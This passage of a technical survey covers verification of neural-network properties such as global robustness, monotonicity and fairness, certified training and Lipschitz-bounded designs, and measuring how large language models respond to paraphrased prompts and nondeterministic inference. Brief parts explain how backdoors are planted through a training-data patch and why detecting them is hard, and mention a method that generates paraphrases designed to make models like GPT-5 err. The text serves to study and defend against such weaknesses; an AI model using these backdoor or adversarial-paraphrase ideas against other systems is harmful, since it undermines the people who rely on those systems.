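Higher thresholds were usually easier to check because fewer inputs qualify. Checking the symmetric condition for the collision-avoidance network took 146 seconds and 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99, but 6,914 seconds and 168,798 splits at τ = 0.6. The test covered only a narrow range for three of that network's five inputs and, as noted earlier, its inputs may never reach the threshold.

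The largest radius tested on the activity network was 0.01. The inputs run from −1 to 1, so this is 1/200 of each sensor's range. At this radius and a threshold of 0.9, TwoSafe proved the symmetric condition in 11 seconds but ran out of time on the asymmetric one. A timeout does not show that the asymmetric condition is false, so TwoSafe may have proved the symmetric condition in more cases partly because it is easier to check.

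The 2024 method proved only the law-school queries in this comparison. On the particle classifier and the collision-avoidance network, it either ran out of time or returned false counterexamples, and on the activity network it ran out of memory. The 2024 paper refers to networks with up to 50 neurons, while the 2026 paper gives 15 ReLU neurons as the largest size tested with the 2024 method. Both figures could be right if the first also counts inputs and outputs. By either count, TwoSafe handles networks at least ten times larger.

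### Bounding the difference with straight lines

Fukuda and colleagues study the (ε, δ) limit on a numerical output, which doesn't involve confidence. They build on RaVeN, a 2024 verifier by Debangshu Banerjee, Changming Xu and Gagandeep Singh. If the input of a ReLU differs by d between the two runs, its output differs by some amount between 0 and d. When d ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, the possible output differences, plotted against d, form two triangles that meet at 0. RaVeN encloses both triangles between the lines 0.5d − 0.1 and 0.5d + 0.1.

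RaVeN also uses what it knows about each run. If a neuron is inactive in both runs, its outputs do not differ at all, and if it is active in both, they differ by exactly d. The example network's first neuron is always active, so it needs no approximation. Let d1 and d2 be the differences in x1 and x2. The difference in the output is then at most

(d1 + d2) + 0.5(d1 − d2) + 0.1 = 1.5·d1 + 0.5·d2 + 0.1

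which cannot exceed 0.3. The lower limit is −0.3 by the same argument.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

SABRE, the tool that Fukuda and colleagues built on RaVeN, adds branch and bound. Verifiers for single runs usually split on whether a neuron is active. SABRE splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in the first run or the second. In the example there are two cases:

1. If d1 ≥ d2, the second neuron's output differs by between 0 and d1 − d2. The total difference is between d1 + d2 and 2·d1.
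2. If d1 ≤ d2, it differs by between d1 − d2 and 0. The total is between 2·d1 and d1 + d2.

All these values lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so a single split gives the exact answer. With the same kind of bounds, splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 in one run would lower the limit to 0.2 on one side but leave it at 0.3 on the other, so the verifier would have to split the second run as well.

| Method | Limit on the difference in output |
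|---|---|
| Separate intervals | ±3 |
| Two halo zonotopes, subtracted at the end | ±0.7 |
| Intervals for the difference | ±0.4 |
| Straight lines for the difference | ±0.3 |
| One split on the sign of the difference | ±0.2 |

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. RaVeN alone solved 115 of them, and SABRE's splitting solved another 204, for a total of 319 (39%). The last column below shows how many problems RaVeN left unsolved but were solved by a variant of SABRE that splits neurons in individual runs.

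| Benchmark | Problems | RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 230 | 42 | 67 | 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Road signs | 117 | 9 | 33 | 23 |

The choice of which neuron to split also matters. SABRE estimates how much each possible split would tighten the final limit and picks the one with the largest estimated effect. With random choices, splitting on differences added 116 problems instead of 204. That is still more than the 98 that the single-run variant added using a similar estimate.

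The exception is CIFAR-10 with a radius of 1/256, where splitting single runs added 16 problems and SABRE added only 5. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the network's many unstable neurons and to the small radius. When two inputs are very close, the limits on their differences are already fairly tight, so splitting them helps little. With a radius of 3/256, SABRE added 8 problems and splitting single runs added 4.

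For the image benchmarks, "global" refers only to a small ball around one chosen image, with a radius of 2/256 to 12/256 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests. A proof covers every pair of close inputs in that ball, which is more than local robustness requires, but it gives no guarantee for images outside the ball.

### Why SABRE can fail to decide

SABRE is sound but incomplete. Even after it has split on every difference, it may still have to approximate the neurons in each run. Consider a network with one input z between −1 and 1 and the output

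ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)

This always equals z, so a shift of 0.1 in z changes the output by exactly 0.1. Suppose z is larger by 0.1 in the first run. SABRE calculates that the first neuron's output rises by between 0 and 0.1 and that the second's falls by between 0 and 0.1. Because the second neuron's output is subtracted from the first's, a fall in the second raises the result, so SABRE's upper limit on the change is 0.2.

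No further split on a difference can help, because the signs of both differences are already known. SABRE therefore cannot prove that the output changes by at most 0.15, although this is true. Splitting on the sign of z in both runs would prove this bound. Fukuda and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of split to future work, since the tool would need a rule for when to switch between them.

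### The minimal globally robust bound

A verifier can search for the lowest threshold that works instead of checking a fixed one. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) calls this threshold the minimal globally robust bound. No allowed perturbation changes the class of any input whose lead is above it.

The example network gives class A a score of 0 and class B a score of N(x) − 1.25. With ε = 0.1, the output changes by at most 0.2, so any input with a lead above 0.2 keeps its class. This threshold cannot be lower, because (0.725, 0.725) has a lead of exactly 0.2 for class B, and reducing both coordinates by 0.1 moves it to the boundary, which belongs to class A. A lead of 0.2 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.55.

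The paper's verifier, VHAGaR, tightens a lower and an upper limit on the bound, so a user can stop at any time and still have a valid range. An attack raises the lower limit. For example, (0.7, 0.7) has a lead of 0.15 but changes class at (0.6, 0.6), so the bound is at least 0.15. A proof lowers the upper limit, and the straight-line calculation above shows that the bound is at most 0.3. VHAGaR formulates the problem as a mixed-integer program. It uses dependencies between the two runs to reduce the number of cases, and it extends attacks on known inputs to unknown ones.

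After three hours, the average gap between VHAGaR's two limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for an earlier global verifier. VHAGaR was also about 131 times faster. A gap of 1.9 could still be wide in practice, depending on the scale of the scores, since multiplying them all by ten would also multiply the gap by ten.

### Difficulty in the worst case

In complexity theory, a requirement is in the class co-NP if every violation has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. For two runs of a ReLU network, the certificate can be a list of the neurons that are active in each run. Once these are known, the network is linear, and a linear program can find inputs that violate the requirement. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known algorithm solves all their instances in polynomial time.

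Wurm (2026) proves that checking non-interference, monotonicity or counterfactual fairness is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Counterfactual fairness requires the predicted class to stay the same when someone's protected attribute changes. Wurm had already proved the monotonicity result in 2025. Checking whether one run's output stays within given limits is also co-NP-complete, so comparing two runs does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

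The proof for monotonicity turns a logical formula into a network. Wurm constructs a network g whose output lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 everywhere if and only if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Adding an input t between 0 and 1 and one more neuron gives the output ReLU(g(z) − t). If g is always 0, this output is always 0, so it never falls. If g(z) is positive for some z, raising t from 0 to g(z) lowers the output from g(z) to 0. A fast, exact test for monotonicity would therefore also be a fast test for whether a formula can be satisfied, the standard example of a hard problem.

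Detecting backdoors is a harder problem. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a network through its training data, such as assigning a chosen class to every image that carries a certain patch. To detect one, a method must decide whether there exists a patch that forces this class for all images, which combines "there exists" with "for all". Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one above co-NP, if each pixel of the patch can take only finitely many values. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most researchers doubt, no method can always solve the problem with a polynomial number of robustness checks. Whether it is equally hard for patches with continuous pixel values is an open question.

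If a hardware fault can alter stored weights, the verifier has to multiply unknown weights by unknown neuron values, so the conditions are no longer linear. Wurm shows that looking for a harmful fault is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLU, and even when the possible faults are very small.

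Tolerating small leaks need not make verification harder. One can require that any two inputs with the same public part give outputs within δ of each other. This requirement uses only "for all" and linear conditions, so by Wurm's general result the problem stays in co-NP. Wurm's replacement for exact non-interference instead compares the sets of outputs from two populations and requires every output in one set to have a close match in the other. This adds a "there exists", which may move the problem up a level of the polynomial hierarchy.

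### Difficulty in practice

Wurm cautions that the equivalence between these problems is "one of complexity only". Doubling the network is a polynomial increase in size, which doesn't change the complexity class. But a verifier that splits on neurons may have far more cases to check. If a network has 30 unstable neurons, two copies can have 60, which raises the maximum number of cases from 2³⁰ to 2⁶⁰, about a billion times as many.

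The size of the domain also affects how hard verification is. Within a radius of 0.1 around (0.8, 0.3), x1 − x2 stays between 0.3 and 0.7, so both neurons of the example network are stable and even a simple verifier needs no splits. Over the whole domain, the second neuron is unstable. In a large network, a small ball around one image can leave most neurons stable, whereas a global requirement covers inputs on both sides of many more neurons' thresholds. Athavale and colleagues report that local tools handle networks with thousands of neurons, while earlier global tools handled only tens.

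A global proof can also take longer for a smaller network. With a radius of 0.001 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric condition for the activity network (500 ReLU neurons, 561 inputs) in 1.4 seconds without splits. For the particle classifier (80 ReLU neurons, 16 inputs), TwoSafe found no answer in two hours. One likely reason is that the activity network's developers trained it with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that tends to make many of them zero.

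## Training and building networks that satisfy the property

When a network fails its requirement, developers can retrain it to try to meet the requirement or replace it with a design that cannot violate it. Retraining works for almost any network but gives a weaker result. Depending on the method, the new network may only tend to be robust, may still need to be verified, or may be guaranteed to meet the requirement.

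### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within each example's perturbation set:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(x′, y) ]

Here y is the correct label. Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, so training uses the x′ found by an attack such as PGD. Each training step attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs.

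The example network earlier gave class A a score of 0 and class B a score of N(x) − 1.25. If A is correct, the cross-entropy loss at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.58. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the attack finds (0.6, 0.6), where the loss is 0.67, and the training step reduces this loss. In a large network, the attack may miss the worst input, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Adversarial training therefore tends to make a network more robust but doesn't guarantee it, and *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that developers can measure the result only with known attacks.

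Adversarially trained networks are also hard to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, and it still classified 73% of the test images correctly. A verifier could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 images.

### Training on the bounds

Certified training replaces the attack with bounds that cover the whole perturbation set. In the example, interval bounds put the output at 1.4 or less, which gives a loss of 0.77. This is an upper bound on the worst loss, so lowering it also limits how high the true loss can go.

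The drawback is that training then favours functions for which interval bounds are tight. For example, removing the second neuron from the example network reduces the output to x1 + x2. This makes the interval bound exact, but it changes the predicted class on 16% of the input domain.

One might expect tighter bounds, such as CROWN's, to work better in training. They usually work worse, which De Palma attributes to the smoother and more continuous loss that intervals produce. Most recent methods mix the two losses:

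(1 − α) · loss under attack + α · loss from intervals

A small α keeps more accuracy on unperturbed inputs, but the mixture no longer bounds the worst-case loss. The property must therefore still be verified after training, usually by branch and bound.

De Palma also uses an adversarially trained "teacher" network. The network to be certified, the "student", learns to imitate the teacher's internal values while training on the mixed loss.

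| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified (first 500 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, the student's ordinary accuracy falls by 23 points, but its robustness can be proved on about a third of the images. Although the student is easier to certify, its accuracy under attack also falls.

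In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) instead train the student to imitate the teacher's class probabilities. They estimate their teachers' certified accuracy at about 0%, but from only ten images per teacher. De Palma's TinyImageNet teacher reached 17.4%, and a network with that certified accuracy would yield no proofs on ten images about one time in seven.

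### From a margin to a certified radius

A known Lipschitz constant makes a separate verifier unnecessary. At (0.5, 0.5) the example network has a margin of 0.25, so the class can change only if the output rises by more than 0.25. In ℓ∞ distance the network's constant is 2, so a perturbation of size r changes the output by at most 2r. The certified radius is therefore

margin / Lipschitz constant = 0.25 / 2 = 0.125

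which is exactly the distance to the class boundary. The calculation needs one run of the network.

The constant is hard to find, but multiplying the constants of the layers gives a quick upper bound. In ℓ∞ distance, a layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix. The first layer has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output layer has the single row (1, 1), so each has a constant of 2. ReLU has a constant of 1. The product is 4, and the radius shrinks to 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625.

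The product combines worst cases of the two neurons that cannot occur together. The interval bounds do the same, and they proved the same radius. In a deep network, these errors multiply. If every two layers unnecessarily double the bound, 20 layers inflate it about a thousandfold.

In ℓ2 distance, a layer's constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, which is √2 for both layers. Their product, 2, is the network's true ℓ2 constant, and the radius is again 0.125. The product is exact here because the first matrix stretches every direction by the same factor. Orthogonal matrices also do this, since they leave all lengths unchanged, so designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks rely on them.

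### Layers with a limited constant

If no layer has a Lipschitz constant above 1, neither does the network. Developers can add a penalty to the loss that pushes each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one, but the matrix rarely becomes exactly orthogonal, so the penalty doesn't guarantee this limit. A stricter method trains an unconstrained matrix θ and calculates the layer's weights from it. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every θ. *LipNeXt* instead updates the weights directly, and each training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another, apart from small rounding errors that the method corrects.

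The sensitivity of transformers is harder to limit because their attention layers multiply functions of the input by each other. An attention layer's sensitivity therefore grows without limit as the input grows, just as the slope of x² grows with x. Instead of attention, LipNeXt shifts parts of the image's internal representation sideways, which mixes neighbouring regions without changing the representation's length as a vector.

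A small Lipschitz constant is useful only with a large margin, so the training loss also has to reward wide gaps between the scores. A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness if the constant is unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but its prediction changed at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

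The Lipschitz bound on these networks holds for every input, but the certified radius differs from input to input and can be close to zero.

### Current certified accuracy

The table shows some of the highest published results for deterministic certificates. SortNet is a network design whose Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ distance is at most 1.

| Data set | Largest change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
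|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | De Palma | 28.62% | 14.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt, extra generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | The same network | 92.7% | 55.8% |
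| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | LipNeXt, trained for this radius | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Two of the classifiers in the earlier comparison of timeouts have certified accuracies of 66.04% on CIFAR-10 and 28.35% on TinyImageNet, slightly higher than those of Melis and colleagues' classifiers.

The ℓ2 results look better partly because the radii are small. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by less than one level out of 255. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best network on RobustBench classifies 73.71% of images correctly under attack, far above the 40.39% certified for SortNet. On ImageNet with an ℓ2 radius of 1, randomized smoothing certifies more images than LipNeXt, but its guarantee is only statistical.

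### Networks that are monotone by construction

Developers can encourage monotonicity by penalizing the network during training whenever its output falls as an input rises. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) calls this soft monotonicity. It doesn't guarantee monotonicity, because the penalty usually applies only at the training examples. Hard monotonicity is built into the network's design. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, raising an input can never lower the output. This guarantee holds for all inputs and needs no verifier.

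With ReLU activations, a network whose weights are all non-negative can produce only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it cannot represent a credit score that rises with income and then levels off. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if the activations alternate between ReLU and its mirror image, −ReLU(−z). Four layers of ordinary ReLU also work if all the weights are zero or negative, because each layer reverses the direction of change and two reversals cancel out. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises until x = 1 and then stays at 1.

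Often only some inputs should have a monotone effect. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method by Runje and Shankaranarayana that constrains the sign of the weights separately for each input, so income can have only a positive effect, debt can have only a negative one, and other inputs can have either.

Restricting the weights rules out some networks that are monotone anyway, such as the example network, which has a negative weight on x2. Because that network is monotone in both inputs, its highest output in a square is at the upper right corner. For a radius of 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5), running it once at (0.6, 0.6) gives the exact maximum of 1.2. Proving this maximum earlier required branch and bound.

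Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this shortcut for systems that change over time, such as road traffic. They train a monotone network as a barrier, a function that is low at the starting states and high at the unsafe ones. The system stays safe if no step can raise the barrier's value from below a chosen level between the two to above it. Because the system is also monotone, checks at the edges of finitely many boxes cover all states. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659.

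### SMiLE: enforcing relations between pairs

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) gives one method for enforcing requirements of the form "if two inputs differ by at most these amounts, their outputs differ by at most those amounts". These requirements include global robustness, monotonicity and a version of individual fairness.

A SMiLE model contains a large network, the backbone, which calculates a list of internal values. Two much simpler networks calculate a lower and an upper limit for each value. The model moves any value outside its limits to the nearest limit, and a linear layer then produces the output. Suppose the limits allow outputs from 0.90 to 1.00 for one input and from 0.95 to 1.05 for a nearby one. The two outputs can then differ by at most 0.15, whatever the backbone calculates. A solver can therefore search for violations without analyzing the backbone.

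Training has three stages:

1. The backbone and both limits learn to fit the data.
2. A solver searches for a pair of inputs that could violate the requirement. Training adds a penalty for that pair, which grows until the violation disappears.
3. Training on the data stops. The method adjusts only the limits and the last layer until the solver proves that no violating pair remains.

If the third stage succeeds, it guarantees the property for the whole input domain. Otherwise, the solver still gives an upper bound on the violation. The third stage succeeded for every model that Francobaldi and colleagues report.

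Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity on nine artificial curves of the form y = x + α·sin(ωx). A monotone model cannot follow a curve downwards, so it loses accuracy wherever the curve dips. They consider the fit acceptable even for curves with large dips. One of the nine curves (α = 2, ω = 0.4) never dips, so it hardly tests the method.

The robustness task was to decide whether an MNIST digit is a zero. The comparison was with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that gives guarantees only around individual images. A network with no robustness training was 99.6% accurate.

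| ℓ∞ radius | SMiLE, ordinary | SMiLE, verified | CROWN-IBP, ordinary | CROWN-IBP, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.80% | 97.57% | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| 0.05 | 97.87% | 94.33% | 99.70% | 99.20% |
| 0.10 | 95.87% | 90.57% | 99.60% | 99.00% |

SMiLE loses up to 3.7 percentage points of ordinary accuracy, a larger loss than it seems. Only about one digit in ten is a zero, so a classifier that always answers "not zero" would be about 90% accurate and perfectly robust. In return, SMiLE took 0.03 seconds to classify and certify 1,000 images, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP.

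SMiLE's design probably explains much of the loss. Let δ be the largest output change the requirement allows. The requirement also applies to two identical inputs, so the limits for any one input can be at most δ apart. SMiLE certifies an answer only if the output is more than δ from the decision threshold, so every output within the limits gives the same answer. The simple networks that set these limits therefore determine every certified answer, and in this test they were linear.

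For fairness, Francobaldi and colleagues used SMiLE to limit how much a change of race alone could alter the score, with data on reoffending, law-school admission and crime rates. SMiLE was about as accurate as an unconstrained network and more accurate than CertiFair, but some of the limits were loose. In the law-school models, the limits ranged from 1 to 5, measured on the score before it is converted to a probability. A change of 5 can move the probability of admission from 8% to 92%.

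### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a result by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict for certain data distributions. For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong input equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 400 weak inputs is 0.1 times the label plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak input is almost useless, but the average of all 400 has the right sign 97.7% of the time.

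An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 can shift every weak input by that much toward the opposite label. The weak inputs then look exactly like those of the opposite label, and a classifier that averages them is right only 2.3% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong input is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both high ordinary accuracy and high accuracy under attack here. To exceed 90% ordinary accuracy, a classifier must sometimes rely on the weak inputs when they contradict the strong one, and the attacker can create that contradiction at will. If the ordinary error rate is e, accuracy under attack is at most 9e, or about 21% when e is 2.3%.

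The main reply is that real classes are well separated, whereas the weak inputs in this example overlap. If any two real images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest real image is right on every real image and robust at radius ε. This proves that such a classifier exists, but not that training can find it from a limited sample. A wide gap also doesn't determine the right label for the inputs in between, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that some of these no longer show a recognisable object.

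*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the robust classifier for two classes with the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible, without assuming that the classes are separated. If the model class is rich enough, the distance between the two classifiers is at most proportional to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the Bayes classifier is. Earlier results on the conflict between robustness and accuracy concerned simple model classes. How much a given distance affects the error rate depends on how many inputs lie close to the boundary.

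Experiments support the idea that larger models reduce the conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), switching from a small to a large CIFAR-10 network raised ordinary accuracy from 92.08% to 94.19% and accuracy at perturbation size 8/255 from 43.45% to 48.27%. The large network still showed a trade-off, since giving unperturbed images more weight in training raised its ordinary accuracy to 94.56% but lowered its accuracy at 8/255 to 46.63%.

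Larger models also need more data. Without extra images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images and a still larger network, these accuracies rose to 92.7% and 55.8%.

On ordinary images, the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is only about one point less accurate than the undefended network listed there. This gap understates the accuracy lost by making a network robust, because the undefended network differed in size and did not have the same extra data. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that the leading result took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Under the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy under attack levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, close to a billion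 times as many as the leading result took.

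## Measuring large language models

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. It splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Users may reword a question, misspell a word or list options in a different order, and they usually expect the answer to stay the same.

### What changes when the input is text

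Text has no natural perturbation radius ε. "Is this drug safe in pregnancy?" and "Is this drug unsafe in pregnancy?" differ by two letters but have opposite answers. "Can pregnant women take this medicine?" shares only one word with the first question but has the same answer. The perturbation set S(x) therefore has to contain the prompts that mean the same as x, and nobody can list them all.

A model must also change its answer when the meaning changes. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested models on negated versions of questions they had answered correctly. Depending on the model, the answer changed in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. A model that overlooks the word "not" can still do well on a test that only rewords questions without changing their meaning, much as a constant classifier is perfectly robust.

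A language model can phrase the same answer in different ways. A program that compares text exactly would count "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as different answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported prompt sensitivity to such rigid scoring. On a set of science questions, the average correlation between model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 when a language model judged the answers instead. Well-designed matching rules gave similarly stable results.

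### Why identical prompts get different answers

A setting called the temperature controls how the system picks each token. At temperatures above 0, the system draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so answers to the same prompt vary. At 0, it always takes the most probable token, but the answers can still differ.

The cause is rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits of every number. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

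Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of addition varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes. The Lab also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the variation comes from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

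These differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can change which token the model chooses when the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. The model then bases every later token on a different text. When Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, it received 80 different texts. With software that adds in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 were identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26.

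LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running language models. Users of commercial services often cannot choose such a mode. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time.

### A procedure for testing prompts

A test has to separate the effect of an edit from the variation that would occur anyway:

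1. Choose edits that occur in ordinary use, such as a different layout, another order of the answer options, spelling mistakes and paraphrases. If the options change places, compare the text of the chosen options and not their letters.
2. Check that each edit preserves the meaning.
3. Send every original prompt several times and record how often the answers disagree.
4. Send the edited prompts and record how often their answers disagree with the originals. Subtract the rate from step 3.

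If identical runs disagree on 3% of questions and edited prompts on 11%, the edits add about 8 points.

For the second step, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used several filters in *Same Question, Different Answers*. GPT-4.1-mini wrote paraphrases, and a program removed those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that both versions asked for the same information, and a second model checked that each version implied the other. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the result in 92% to 98% of cases, so a few apparent failures may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning.

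The model that writes the paraphrases should preferably not be one of those tested. In *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026), paraphrasing moved Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of a specialised search system. But Claude Opus 4.7 had written the paraphrases, so their style may have favoured it. Faghih and colleagues' study has the same weakness, because GPT-4.1-mini was among the models they tested.

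The third step shows whether a difference is large enough to matter. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested language models that grade other models' work. For one judge, changing the temperature moved its agreement with the reference grades by at most 0.6 points on 3,771 records, whereas changing the structure of its prompt moved it by more than 5 points. The size of the prompt effect varied with which judge graded which model. A model whose answers vary little between identical runs may still not be robust. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models gave very stable answers to each of two similar prompts, but the answers differed between the prompts.

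### Equal accuracy with different answers

Three measures describe the effect of prompt versions on a set of questions:

- The spread is the highest accuracy of any version minus the lowest.
- The worst-version accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any single version.
- The disagreement rate is the share of questions on which two versions give different answers.

The first two can look perfect when the third is poor. Suppose two prompts each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The spread is 0 and the worst-version accuracy is 80%, but the number of questions on which one prompt is right and the other wrong depends on how the errors overlap:

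| | Same 20 errors | Independent errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with both prompts | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Right with at least one | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| Right with only one | 0% | 32% | 40% |

If the two prompts share no errors, each gets a different 20 questions wrong, so their answers differ on 40 questions. In the first column, both prompts get the same 20 questions wrong but may give different wrong answers, so the disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

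Faghih and colleagues also report the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every version. This share can fall but never rise as a tester adds versions. If a model independently has a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, it answers all ten versions of a question correctly only about 60% of the time. The share therefore means little without the number of versions.

### Results for recent models

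*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites early work from 2024 in which switching between equivalent prompt formats changed accuracy by up to 76 points. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

Faghih and colleagues found much smaller changes in accuracy, usually below 5 points, across 13 models. The table gives their results for two of the models. The "majority" is the most common result across all versions of a question.

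| Questions | Model | Original accuracy | Change with majority | Original differs from majority | Results vary between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 1,129 facts | GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | +0.1 | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| | Qwen-3 32B | 4.2% | −0.7 | 15.0% | 35.5% |
| TruthfulQA, 511 common misconceptions | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | −1.2 | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| | Qwen-3 32B | 65.2% | −2.8 | 13.7% | 25.8% |
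| GSM8K, 989 school maths problems | GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | −0.4 | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| | Qwen-3 32B | 94.2% | −1.9 | 4.1% | 16.5% |

On TruthfulQA, the small Qwen-3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy with the original wording as with the majority, but the two results differed for 23.1% of questions.

Some of these differences are switches between a wrong answer and no attempt, because answers to factual questions are graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Qwen-3 32B was correct on only 4.2% of SimpleQA questions with the original wording and 3.5% with the majority, so correctness can differ on at most 7.7% of them. At least 7.3 percentage points of its 15.0% must therefore be switches between a wrong answer and no attempt. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding to exclude random sampling, but on a shared server this does not remove the effect of batch size.

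Larger Qwen-3 models were more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering. Asking a model to paraphrase the question before answering raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but mostly because they attempted more questions. For Qwen-3 8B, correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and incorrect ones from 48.3% to 76.3%.

Newer models still fail on some paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a model built to write paraphrases that cause errors. GPT-5 failed on 5% to 10% of the questions it had originally answered correctly when given a single paraphrase of each, and on 12% to 26% when given several and counted as failing if it got any of them wrong. These figures come from a search for failures, so they do not estimate how often ordinary rewording would cause an error.

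Some benchmarks report only overall rates before and after paraphrasing, which do not show how many individual outcomes changed. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories, one failure rate of Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 36% to 34% on 50 samples after paraphrasing. The outcome could have changed on as few as one sample or as many as 35.

### Consistency tests as hyperproperties

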